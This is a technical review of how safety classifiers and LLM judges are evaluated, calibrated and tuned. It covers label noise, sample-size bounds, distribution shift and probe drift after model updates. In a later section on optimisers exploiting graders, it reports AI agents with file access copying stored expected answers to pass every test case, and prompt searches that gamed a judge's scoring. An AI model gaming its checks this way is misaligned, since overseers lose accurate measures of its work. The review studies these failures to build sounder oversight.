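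In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison, on three datasets unrelated to safety. Training on vote shares was at least as accurate as training on majority labels, and the predictions were 32% closer to the annotators' distribution. In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) left the grader's weights unchanged and used individual ratings to train a small add-on that adjusts the grader's internal state. This raised the average correlation with human scores from 0.45 to 0.58.

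The best evidence on safety judgements comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harm of the same 150 prompts, most of them borderline. On a scale from 0 to 1, the yes-or-no verdicts of WildGuard, a public safety classifier, differed from people's ratings by 0.40 on average, slightly worse than random guessing at 0.39. Its probabilities differed by 0.36. GPT-4.1's average error was 0.26 without examples and 0.25 when it was given the average ratings of 100 other prompts. When it was given one person's own ratings of those prompts instead, its average error in predicting that person's remaining ratings was 0.20.

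A public filter can't make a separate decision for each user, so someone still has to decide how many people must object before it blocks an item. The formula for weighing misses against false alarms doesn't settle this, because the score is now the share of people who consider the item harmful. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives a threshold of 1/11, and a filter using it would block anything that at least one person in eleven considers harmful.

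### Random mistakes and one-sided mistakes

Some labels are simply wrong. Suppose a share $\eta$ of test labels are wrong at random and a classifier has a true error rate of $e$. The classifier appears to make an error when it is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round:

$$e_{\text{measured}} = e(1-\eta) + (1-e)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)e$$

If 5% of labels are wrong, a perfect classifier has a measured error rate of 5%, one with a true error rate of 2% has a measured rate of 6.8%, and one with a true error rate of 4% has a measured rate of 8.6%. The ranking stays the same, but telling the last two apart takes about three times as many labels as it would if every label were correct.

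Random mistakes in training labels also do fairly little damage if the classes are balanced, as LeanGuard's small loss with 30% of its labels corrupted suggests. One-sided mistakes do more harm. Let $\rho_0$ be the share of acceptable items that annotators mark as harmful, and $\rho_1$ the share of harmful items that they mark as acceptable. An item with a true probability $p$ of being harmful then has a harmful label with probability $\rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)p$. The classifier with the lowest error count flags the item when this exceeds one half, which means

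$$p > \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

If annotators mislabel harmful and harmless items at the same rate, the boundary stays at 0.5. If they overlook 30% of harmful items and make no other mistakes, it moves to 0.71, and the classifier learns to pass items whose probability of being harmful is between 0.5 and 0.71. If they overlook more than half, the classifier with the fewest errors counted against their labels flags nothing.

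A developer who estimates probabilities and knows the two rates can solve for $p$ and correct the threshold without retraining, while one who trained to minimise the error count has to reweight the errors and train again. Either way, experts have to relabel a sample carefully to estimate the rates, and the correction fails if the labelling mistakes are concentrated in one kind of content.

When harm is rare, random labelling mistakes mostly mark acceptable outputs as harmful. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful and 1% of all labels are wrong, about 99 acceptable outputs are labelled harmful and only one harmful output is labelled acceptable. Half of the outputs labelled harmful are actually acceptable, so a perfect classifier would have a measured recall of 50%.

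One-sided mistakes also arise when annotators answer a different question from the one a developer needs answered. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) checked two public sets of paired answers that developers often use for safety training. In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators had picked the safer of two answers, but 82% of the preferred answers were still unsafe. In HH-RLHF, annotators had picked the more helpful answer, and 87% of the rejected answers were safe. Only 12% of the pairs in the two sets had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

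Better labels don't always bring large gains. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) replaced the labels of a widely used safety dataset with new human ones and kept the prompts and training method the same. This raised the classifier's F1 from 0.800 to 0.811.

### A judge that was right 93% of the time

Kumar, Smith and Yadav used GPT-4o-mini to make their safety judgements. To check its judgements, they labelled 200 responses themselves without seeing them, and their labels matched the model's on 93% of the responses.

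| | People: harmful | People: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 99 | 1 |
| Judge: safe | 13 | 87 |

Thirteen of the 14 disagreements were harmful responses that the judge labelled safe. The team also used this judge to clean its training data, so some harmful responses probably remain among the examples labelled safe.

The team deliberately drew 100 responses that the judge had called safe and 100 that it had called harmful, so the 93% isn't the accuracy to expect in use. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses and the audit's rates apply. About 99 of the flagged responses would be harmful, but so would about 117 (13%) of the 900 it passed. The measured harm rate would be 10% when the true rate was about 22%, and the judge would miss more than half of the harmful responses. The sample included responses from models with no safety training, so the share of passed responses that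 are harmful would probably be lower for a safer model. Kumar, Smith and Yadav describe the underestimate as mild, but the results from the balanced sample don't rule out a large one.

Other judges make more false alarms than misses. The two judges in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* made six and seven false alarms and one miss each when compared with human labels of unsafe compliance. Developers therefore need to measure which kind of error is more common for each judge and task.

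### Learning from imperfect rewards

When a reasoning grader earns a reward for matching the label, a wrong label rewards the wrong verdict. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in mathematics and programming, where an automatic checker, or verifier, decides whether an answer is right. If the verifier accepts a share $\rho_0$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho_1$ of right ones, the average reward is

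$$\rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,r^*$$

where $r^*$ is the correct reward, 1 or 0. The factor $J = 1-\rho_0-\rho_1$ is the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows in theory, and in programming tests with artificial noise, that a model improves if $J$ is positive and gets worse if it is negative. While $J$ is positive, the noise mainly slows learning.

Real training runs are less predictable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that flipped the rewards on 40% of questions. Every attempt at an affected question got the wrong reward, much as it would with a wrong human label. A Qwen model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without flipped rewards, while a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

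Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. Right answers then receive 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and wrong ones receive 0, as intended. But the correction requires knowing both error rates, and dividing by a small $J$ greatly magnifies the noise.

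The forward correction needs only $\rho_1$. It gives accepted answers a weight of $\rho_1$ and rejected ones a weight of $\rho_1 - 1$, here 0.2 and −0.8. The weights average 0 for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training makes wrong answers less likely, which makes right ones more likely. Both corrections must be applied after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them, as it cancels a heavier penalty for misses.

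Cai and colleagues estimated $\rho_1$ during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of the answers their rule-based verifier had rejected. The forward correction raised average scores on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models. The gains were much larger with artificial noise that depended on the answer's format. With that noise, uncorrected training lowered the average from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%.

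The corrections assume that labelling errors are unrelated to what the model tends to get wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. Safety labels may well have this problem, since a disguised attack that fools annotators could also fool the grader. If so, rechecking those labels is safer than adjusting the reward.

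### How many labels a low error rate needs

Even perfect labels can't confirm a very low error rate if there are too few of them. Suppose a filter catches all $n$ harmful examples in a test. If its true miss rate were $r$, the chance of this would be $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a classifier misses none of 300 harmful examples, its miss rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. Showing that its false-alarm rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 acceptable examples with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one.

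Harmful examples are harder to collect than harmless ones. If 1% of outputs are harmful, finding 300 by random sampling requires labelling about 30,000 outputs. Labelling only the outputs that an existing filter flags takes less work, but the sample then excludes the harmful outputs the filter misses.

Wrong labels matter more as the target gets stricter. If 3 of the 3,000 examples labelled acceptable are actually harmful, a perfect filter flags all three, and these count as false alarms. The upper bound on its false-alarm rate then rises from 0.1% to about 0.26%. A developer aiming for 0.1% should have experts recheck every counted error.

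### Picking the best of many candidates

The bounds above hold for one classifier or prompt chosen before the test. In the earlier example, twenty prompts all had a true error rate of 10% and made their errors independently, but the best one had a measured error rate of about 6% on 200 labels. On 100 labels, the best prompt makes about 5 errors. In 38% of such tests it makes four or fewer, and a 95% bound that ignores the other 19 prompts then falls below the true rate of 10%. With 1,000 labels, the best prompt's measured rate would typically be about 8%. The gap between the measured and true rates is also smaller when the prompts are similar, because similar prompts tend to make the same errors.

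This selection bias affects all three approaches to different degrees. It is small when setting one threshold, because neighbouring thresholds give nearly the same verdicts. It can be larger with a prompt optimiser, which may try hundreds of drafts. Training a large model on the error count selects from far more possible classifiers, so the model's training errors are a poor guide to its true error rate.

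The simplest remedy is to test the winning prompt on a fresh set of labels. On 100 new labels, the prompt will make about 10 errors on average. If the developer uses those results to revise the prompt again, the fresh set becomes a tuning set too.

Developers who can't afford new labels for each candidate can reuse a test set if they divide the permitted chance of a misleading bound among the candidates, as CPS does. With 20 candidates and a 5% chance overall, bounding the miss rate at 1% takes about 600 harmful examples without a miss, compared with 300 for a single candidate. The number of examples grows slowly with the number of candidates, and 8,000 candidates would need about 1,200.

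This calculation assumes that the candidates were fixed in advance. If a developer writes each new prompt after seeing the last result, the prompts can become fitted to the quirks of the test set. CRISP limits this by returning very little information from its certification data. For example, if a developer follows a fixed procedure and learns only "pass" or "fail" from each of ten tests, there are at most 1,024 possible sequences of answers, and so at most 1,024 possible final prompts. About 1,000 harmful examples without a miss are then enough to bound the final prompt's miss rate at 1%. Reporting exact error counts would allow far more possible outcomes, so a valid bound would need many more labels.

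## Whether a tuned grader keeps its error rate on new data

A test set bounds a grader's error rate only for items from the same source, and the items change once the grader is in use. Users raise new subjects, and companies replace the models whose outputs the grader judges. A grader usually loses little accuracy on fresh items of the same kind, but it can lose most of its accuracy on a new subject or format. If a classifier reads a language model's internal state and the company updates that model, the classifier may still rank items almost as well as before, but with its threshold in the wrong place.

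### New items of the same kind

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had language models turn structured facts into sentences in four languages. Other models rated each sentence's faithfulness to the facts from 1 to 5. The team labelled 540 sentences by hand and revised the judge's prompt until the judge's scores followed these labels more closely. They then froze the prompt, labelled another 108 sentences chosen in the same way, and compared several judges on both sets. The table gives weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so scores of 5 and 1 count sixteen times as much as scores of 5 and 4.

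| Judge | Kappa, 540 tuning items | Kappa, 108 new items | Exact agreement, tuning | Exact agreement, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

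Four of the five judges did at least as well on the new sentences as on the old ones. DeepSeek, the model the team had used while revising the prompt, did worse, and Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting. The other judges' results support this, because they suggest that the new sentences were no harder.

The four stable rows are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody revised the prompt to fix those judges' mistakes, so the 540 sentences were nearly as new to them as the 108. Only the DeepSeek judge was tuned against its own errors and then tested on new items, and it got worse. Some of the drop may be chance, since the fall in exact agreement amounts to about seven sentences, and each sentence had only one human label.

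The team made Kimi K3 its main judge, which changed the study's conclusion. False input facts lowered faithfulness by 0.177 points according to DeepSeek's scores, but by 0.049 according to Kimi's.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a better result on a much smaller scale. After the judge received worked examples drawn from 20 human-labelled samples, its alignment with human scores on the ten remaining samples rose from 0.80 to 0.86, but ten samples are too few to rule out luck.

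A held-out set that shares questions with the tuning set makes a judge look more accurate than it is on new questions. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem. They then tested the judges on new answers, both to problems from the training set and to unseen problems. Nearly all the judges did worse on the unseen problems. A developer should therefore split the data by question rather than by answer.

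### New subjects and formats

Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of newly written ones (Young, 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*). The difference may be partly because its training data included benchmark prompts.

Ordinary changes of subject can also cause large differences in a classifier's performance. Kang and colleagues built their benchmark from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains. For each rule they extracted, a language model wrote items that break it and acceptable items on the same topic. The table gives F1 scores for four of the 19 classifiers they tested.

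| Classifier | Messaging | EU AI Act | GDPR | Finance | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| MDJudge 2 | 73.7 | 64.0 | 81.7 | 76.9 | 56.5 | 89.1 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 86.5 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 67.9 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 63.8 | 85.0 |

Some domains are harder than others. None of the 19 classifiers caught more than 56.1% of the harmful items about code. The classifiers' ranking also changes between domains, whereas differences in difficulty alone would leave it roughly the same. WildGuard beat MDJudge 2 by 9.6 points on finance but trailed it by 15.3 points on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

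A newer version of a classifier can also do worse on some data. From Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 4, F1 rose from 49.7 to 62.1 on messaging but fell from 47.8 to 5.3 on rules from the EU AI Act. A developer who tested the upgrade only on chat messages would have missed the drop.

Some of these errors come from differences in policy. A classifier trained on one company's list of harms may apply that list correctly and still pass an item that breaks a rule in the EU AI Act. A developer who needs to enforce the Act would count this as a miss, but the classifier's original error count would not have included it, because the labels followed the company's list.

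A change of format can hurt a classifier's performance as much as a change of subject. Most safety classifiers were trained to classify prompts or replies, but an AI agent produces a trace, a long record of its tool calls and their results. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on agent traces and on two benchmarks, PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, which require the classifier to apply a policy supplied with each item. The scores are again F1.

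| Classifier | Agent traces | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| UniGuard 0.6B, cross-entropy only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| UniGuard 0.6B, full training | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

The smallest Qwen3Guard scored 85.2 on a standard set of chat prompts and 9.8 on agent traces. Neither the larger version nor PolicyGuard, a model specialised for policy violations, scored higher on the traces.

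To train UniGuard, Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each one as a conversation, an agent trace and a trace of several agents working together. They fine-tuned the small Qwen3Guard model on all these versions, using a cross-entropy loss with two extra terms. One term makes the model's internal representations of the same case more similar across formats. The other penalises confidence that doesn't match how reliably the model judges the case across formats, and penalises overconfidence most.

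F1 rose by an average of 45.1 points over the three benchmarks, and scores on ordinary prompts and replies barely changed. Cross-entropy alone, on the same data, raised F1 by 32.1 points, so most of the improvement came from training on more formats, and less from the change of loss. The test is also easier than a completely new format would be, because UniGuard's training data included agent traces, though not in the benchmark's layout.

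The original Qwen3Guard had a calibration error of 2 to 9 points on ordinary prompts and replies, but 39 to 50 points on the three new benchmarks. Developers who first estimated probabilities with it, then calculated a threshold from the relative seriousness of misses and false alarms, would have got a badly wrong threshold on the new data. UniGuard's extra term reduced the error on those benchmarks to between 6 and 10 points. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales all the scores by one fitted number, left it between 12 and 23.

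### New models writing the outputs

A new model's outputs differ from an older model's even when the subject and format stay the same. Singh, Xu and colleagues trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Every judge trained on the mathematics problems lost accuracy. Retraining on the newer models' answers helped in every case, by up to 7.6 points with DPO but only minimally with ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned judges therefore probably lost accuracy mostly because the newer answers were harder to judge, rather than because their training data was outdated.

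Detectors of AI-written text can fail much more abruptly. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. They trained detectors on each vendor's earlier versions and set the thresholds to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. For 18 of the 20 versions with a predecessor, the detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites. They caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'.

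A safety classifier should depend less on word choice than these detectors do, so its losses may be smaller. But the pattern is a warning to anyone who uses a grader on model outputs, since a run of successful updates didn't show that the next one would be safe. Checking the false-alarm rate would not have helped, because the human-written abstracts hadn't changed.

When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 version-specific detectors together to cover every version, the detectors wrongly flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts. A single detector trained on rewrites from all 23 versions wrongly flagged 0.8%, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

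### An update to the model underneath

Some safety classifiers are probes, small linear classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway, but a new version of the model may compute different ones. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how this affects probes across 16 updates of public models, repeating two on a second dataset for a total of 18 tests. They trained each probe on the old model, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and ran it unchanged on the new model.

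The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model. The ranking of prompts barely changed. The chance that a random harmful prompt scored above a random benign one went from 91.7% to 91.1%, and no other test showed a bigger change. Harmful prompts scored higher as well as benign ones, so recall rose from 39.6% to 79.1%.

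The one test in the other direction is more worrying for safety. Recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5% when a later chat version of Mistral replaced an earlier one, although false alarms also fell by about 95%. The ranking again barely changed, so a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed both failures.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If benign prompts have normally distributed scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the false-alarm rate at threshold $T$ is

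$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{T - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean gives 1%. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean, and the rate becomes 15%. Harmful prompts have moved up by the same amount, so the ranking is exactly as before.

Real updates also change the spread of the scores. In the second group of tests, Shire and Kim shifted and stretched the old benign scores to match the new mean and spread. This reproduced the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, compared with 46 when they only shifted the scores.

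Running stored benign prompts through the updated model and setting the threshold so that 1% of their new scores reach it corrects the false-alarm rate, because that rate depends only on how benign prompts score. This needs no new labels, and it preserves recall to the extent that the updated model still ranks prompts as well as the old one did. In the nine tests of the first group, resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Recall stayed close to its old level or rose, except when the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model. In that case recall fell from 39.6% to 35.1% on one dataset and from 71.3% to 62.6% on the other, so the chat version ranked the highest-scoring prompts less accurately.

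As with the conformal threshold, harmful prompts hidden among the stored ones push the reset threshold too high. Ten very high-scoring harmful prompts among the 1,000 stored were enough to cut recall below 2%.

This repair would work just as well for a probe trained on the error count, because resetting the threshold restores the old verdicts whenever an update shifts all the scores equally. A grader that returns only a verdict has no threshold to reset, so after an update its developer has to check it against labels again and perhaps revise its instructions.

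### Whether training on the count makes the losses worse

No published study appears to have trained the same safety classifier once on the error count and once on cross-entropy, then compared the two on a new kind of data. The probes and UniGuard's models were trained with cross-entropy or a loss built on it, so training on the error count can't explain their failures. These studies show that tuned classifiers in general can lose accuracy when the data or the underlying model changes. A direct test would hold out one domain, train a small encoder once with each loss on the same labels, and compare the errors on the held-out domain. This would take fairly little compute.

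*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) offers the closest comparison. It compares models trained using GRPO with a reward for correct decisions to models fine-tuned on the decision itself, which amounts to training with cross-entropy. The GRPO models were 3% more accurate on average but remained extremely overconfident. The fine-tuned models were better calibrated, including on data unlike their training set. These results favour cross-entropy if an operator needs probabilities, but they don't show which method loses more accuracy on new data.

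Evidence from graders is mixed. *RSafe* reports that its safety model, trained with a right-or-wrong reward, handled unseen categories of harm and new jailbreaks better than models trained in existing ways. That model also reasons before its verdict and reads the current policy in its prompt, so the reward may not explain the better results. In *JudgePanel* (2026), judges trained only by reinforcement learning scored below judges of similar size that had started with fine-tuning. Singh, Xu and colleagues found that judges fine-tuned on correct judgements usually lost the least performance on unseen questions, but no training method was consistently better on newer models' answers.

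*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* describes a risk of training a model to minimise its error count. When the harmless examples used for reinforcement learning resembled those from earlier fine-tuning, the reward became nearly perfect while accuracy on harmless test items fell. Including harmless datasets that the model hadn't seen before fixed the problem, as broader data did for UniGuard.

Research on reasoning tasks also shows no general winner between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that fine-tuning beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on the same questions by 95.1% to 86.6% in mathematics and by 63.3% to 51.2% in difficult science, but warns that the rewards and total compute weren't fully matched. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) shows that it matters when fine-tuning stops. A Llama model's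 score on an unfamiliar common-sense test fell from 81% at its best checkpoint to 62% by the end of fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 69%. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) shows theoretically that fine-tuning can generalise well if its training answers sufficiently cover the methods needed for the new problems.

There is some evidence that giving less weight to easy items helps on new data. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (Rajič, Stresec and colleagues, 2022) replaced cross-entropy with focal loss, $-(1-p)^\gamma \log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct label. With $\gamma = 2$, an item at $p = 0.95$ contributes 1/400 of its cross-entropy loss. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, this raised accuracy on unfamiliar data and slightly lowered it on familiar data, though other methods designed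 to stop models relying on shortcuts did better. The result fits the argument that extra confidence on easy items is wasted effort. But focal loss still gives badly wrong items almost their full cross-entropy loss, so it doesn't protect against mislabelled examples as the error count does.

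## What happens when an optimiser exploits the count or the grader

New data can raise a grader's error rate by accident. An optimiser does damage more systematically, because it keeps any change that scores well, even one that only exploits a flaw in the scoring. The search that tunes a grader can lower the error count without improving the grader, and a model trained on a grader's scores can learn to raise those scores without giving better answers.

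### A lower error from an empty rubric

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes several months of running automatic prompt searches in production. One search tuned a judge that rated code repositories from 1 to 5. A second language model rewrote the judge's instructions, and the search kept the version whose ratings were closest to a set of reference scores.

In an early prototype, the second model replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. With nothing to grade against, the judge returned prose without ratings. The software that read its output filled in a 3 for each missing rating, so every repository got a 3. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because the reference scores were closer to 3 than to the many 4s and 5s the original judge had given. The search therefore picked the empty rubric, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

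Suppose four repositories have reference scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge's mean error is 1, although it ranks the repositories perfectly and subtracting one point from each score would remove the error. Giving every repository a 3 has a mean error of only 0.5. Similarly, when harm is rare, a classifier that flags nothing can make fewer errors than a working one.

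A held-out set would not have exposed this flaw, because the software would have given every repository in it a 3 too. Counting an unreadable answer as the largest possible error would have removed the incentive.

### A wrong label that removed correct rules

Another search tuned a system that checks contracts for violations. A script had converted reviewers' feedback into labels, and it marked a clause as compliant whenever a particular piece of text was missing from the record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. The script labelled one agreement "compliant" for this reason, although its mandatory tax clauses were missing. The system correctly flagged the omission, but the evaluation counted this as a false alarm. The search then deleted the tax rules from the system's instructions, which improved the measured score but made the system worse at finding violations.

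Held-out labels from the same script could contain the same mistake. A person who checks the counted errors before the search acts on them has a better chance of finding it, because a correct verdict is counted as an error when its label is wrong.

### Tuning that did not carry over

Wahi also tuned the code judge on 15 repositories until it agreed exactly with the reference score on 80% of them. With the same instructions, the judge agreed exactly on 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 54 include those 15, as the description suggests, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

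Some of this drop may come from the labels. Senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 repositories. A model scored the other 39, after tuning brought its scores to within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, so the full-set figure mostly measures agreement with another model.

Six versions of the judge's instructions gave these results on all 54 repositories:

| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Repositories matched | Mean error |
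|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting rubric | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter score definitions | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added verification steps | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reason before score | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of edits to the rubric did not improve agreement. Agreement rose in the sixth round, which kept the rubric's wording and only made the judge write its reason before its score. According to Wahi, a judge that gives the score first then justifies whatever number it chose. The gain was five repositories over the previous round and three over the starting rubric, each from a single run, so its size is uncertain. It may not carry over to safety filters, since Na found that written reasoning made no difference to a Llama safety classifier's F1.

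### Checks that the optimiser cannot argue with

Wahi's remedy is to let language models propose and review changes but leave the final decision to fixed rules:

- Mechanical checks reject any change that makes too many edits, adds more than one example, tells the system to read files or run commands, or breaks the output format. A language model's approval can't override a rejection.
- The software splits the cases once, at the start, and freezes the split. The models that write and review changes see only training cases, and the software records only the overall pass rate on the held-out ones.
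- Each set of cases includes at least one that no honest system can pass. A perfect score then triggers an audit.

The third idea came by accident from a contract case that wrongly required the system to flag the full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation. AI agents with file access passed all 47 cases in that set, including this one, because they had found stored results from earlier runs and copied the expected answers. Without file access, the same system passed 32 of the 47 cases (68.1%).

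Over about 50 rounds of tuning, the checks recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Six of these involved changes that had passed the mechanical checks and the language model's review, and only running the system again showed that they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The total is a poor measure of what the automatic checks prevented, because it also includes the empty rubric, which only a human audit caught, according to another part of the report.

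The evidence that tuning under these checks generalises is weak. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this parallel rise unlikely to be coincidence. Most of the other sets had fewer than 20 cases. The report has one author, covers one family of models on private systems, and includes no comparison with the same searches run without the checks. It shows that these failures happen in practice but doesn't establish how often.

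In one of its cases, the search exploited the grader. The grader compared the contract system's explanations with those of reviewers and favoured certain standard terms. The search rewrote the system's instructions so that every explanation opened with those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding defects.

### Earlier evidence from translation

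Translation researchers had met a related problem by 2010. Newer automatic metrics matched human judgements of translations better than BLEU did, so tuning a system to them should have produced translations that people preferred. In *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) tested this by tuning the same systems to different metrics with Och's line search, then asking people to compare the results on 200 sentences per language.

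For Chinese to English, people preferred the system tuned to BLEU by 57.5% to 42.5% (p = 0.02) over the one tuned to TERp, a newer metric that counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference. For Arabic, they preferred the BLEU-tuned system by 62% to 38% over one tuned to a version of METEOR, another newer metric, even though that version's settings had been chosen to match human rankings. The systems tuned to BLEU and TERp were about equal for Arabic.

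With 25 pairs of systems compared, a single result at p = 0.02 could be chance, but the Arabic preference for BLEU over METEOR was much stronger (p < 0.001). Exploitation is one possible explanation. Another is that the search had more trouble with TERp, since systems tuned to it varied much more between repeated runs. Either way, a metric's agreement with people on existing translations was a poor guide to the results of tuning on it.

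### How far optimisation can go before quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a large reward model, which scores answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked them with the large model, whose score they called the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

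The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the resulting answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The gold score then closely follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the peak is a gold score of 1.0 at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 gives $d = 3.16$ and a gold score of only 0.66. For reinforcement learning the formula is $R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which also rises and then falls.

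Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with a mean of zero and with variances $V$ and $N$. An answer with proxy score $x$ then has an expected gold score of

$$\frac{V}{V+N}\,x$$

If $V$ is 1 and $N$ is 0.25, a proxy score of 2 means an expected gold score of 1.6, and a proxy score of 3 means 2.4. The expected gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. A constant bias can't cause a fall either, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, because it only shifts the proxy's curve up or down. The most likely cause of a fall is a type of bad answer that the proxy overrates and that optimisation makes more common.

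Larger proxies and more training labels both improved the gold score. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had only the same effect as stopping early. Stopping at the right moment requires some estimate of the gold score, which a developer with only the proxy lacks.

### Judges that rewarded invented refusals

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) repeated this design with modern judges. The gold-standard judge was again a model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9. Its scores on about 164,000 examples served as labels for training smaller Qwen3 judges. Some were trained to give a score directly, and others to reason before scoring. The reasoning judges were trained first to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then by reinforcement learning that rewarded them for matching its score.

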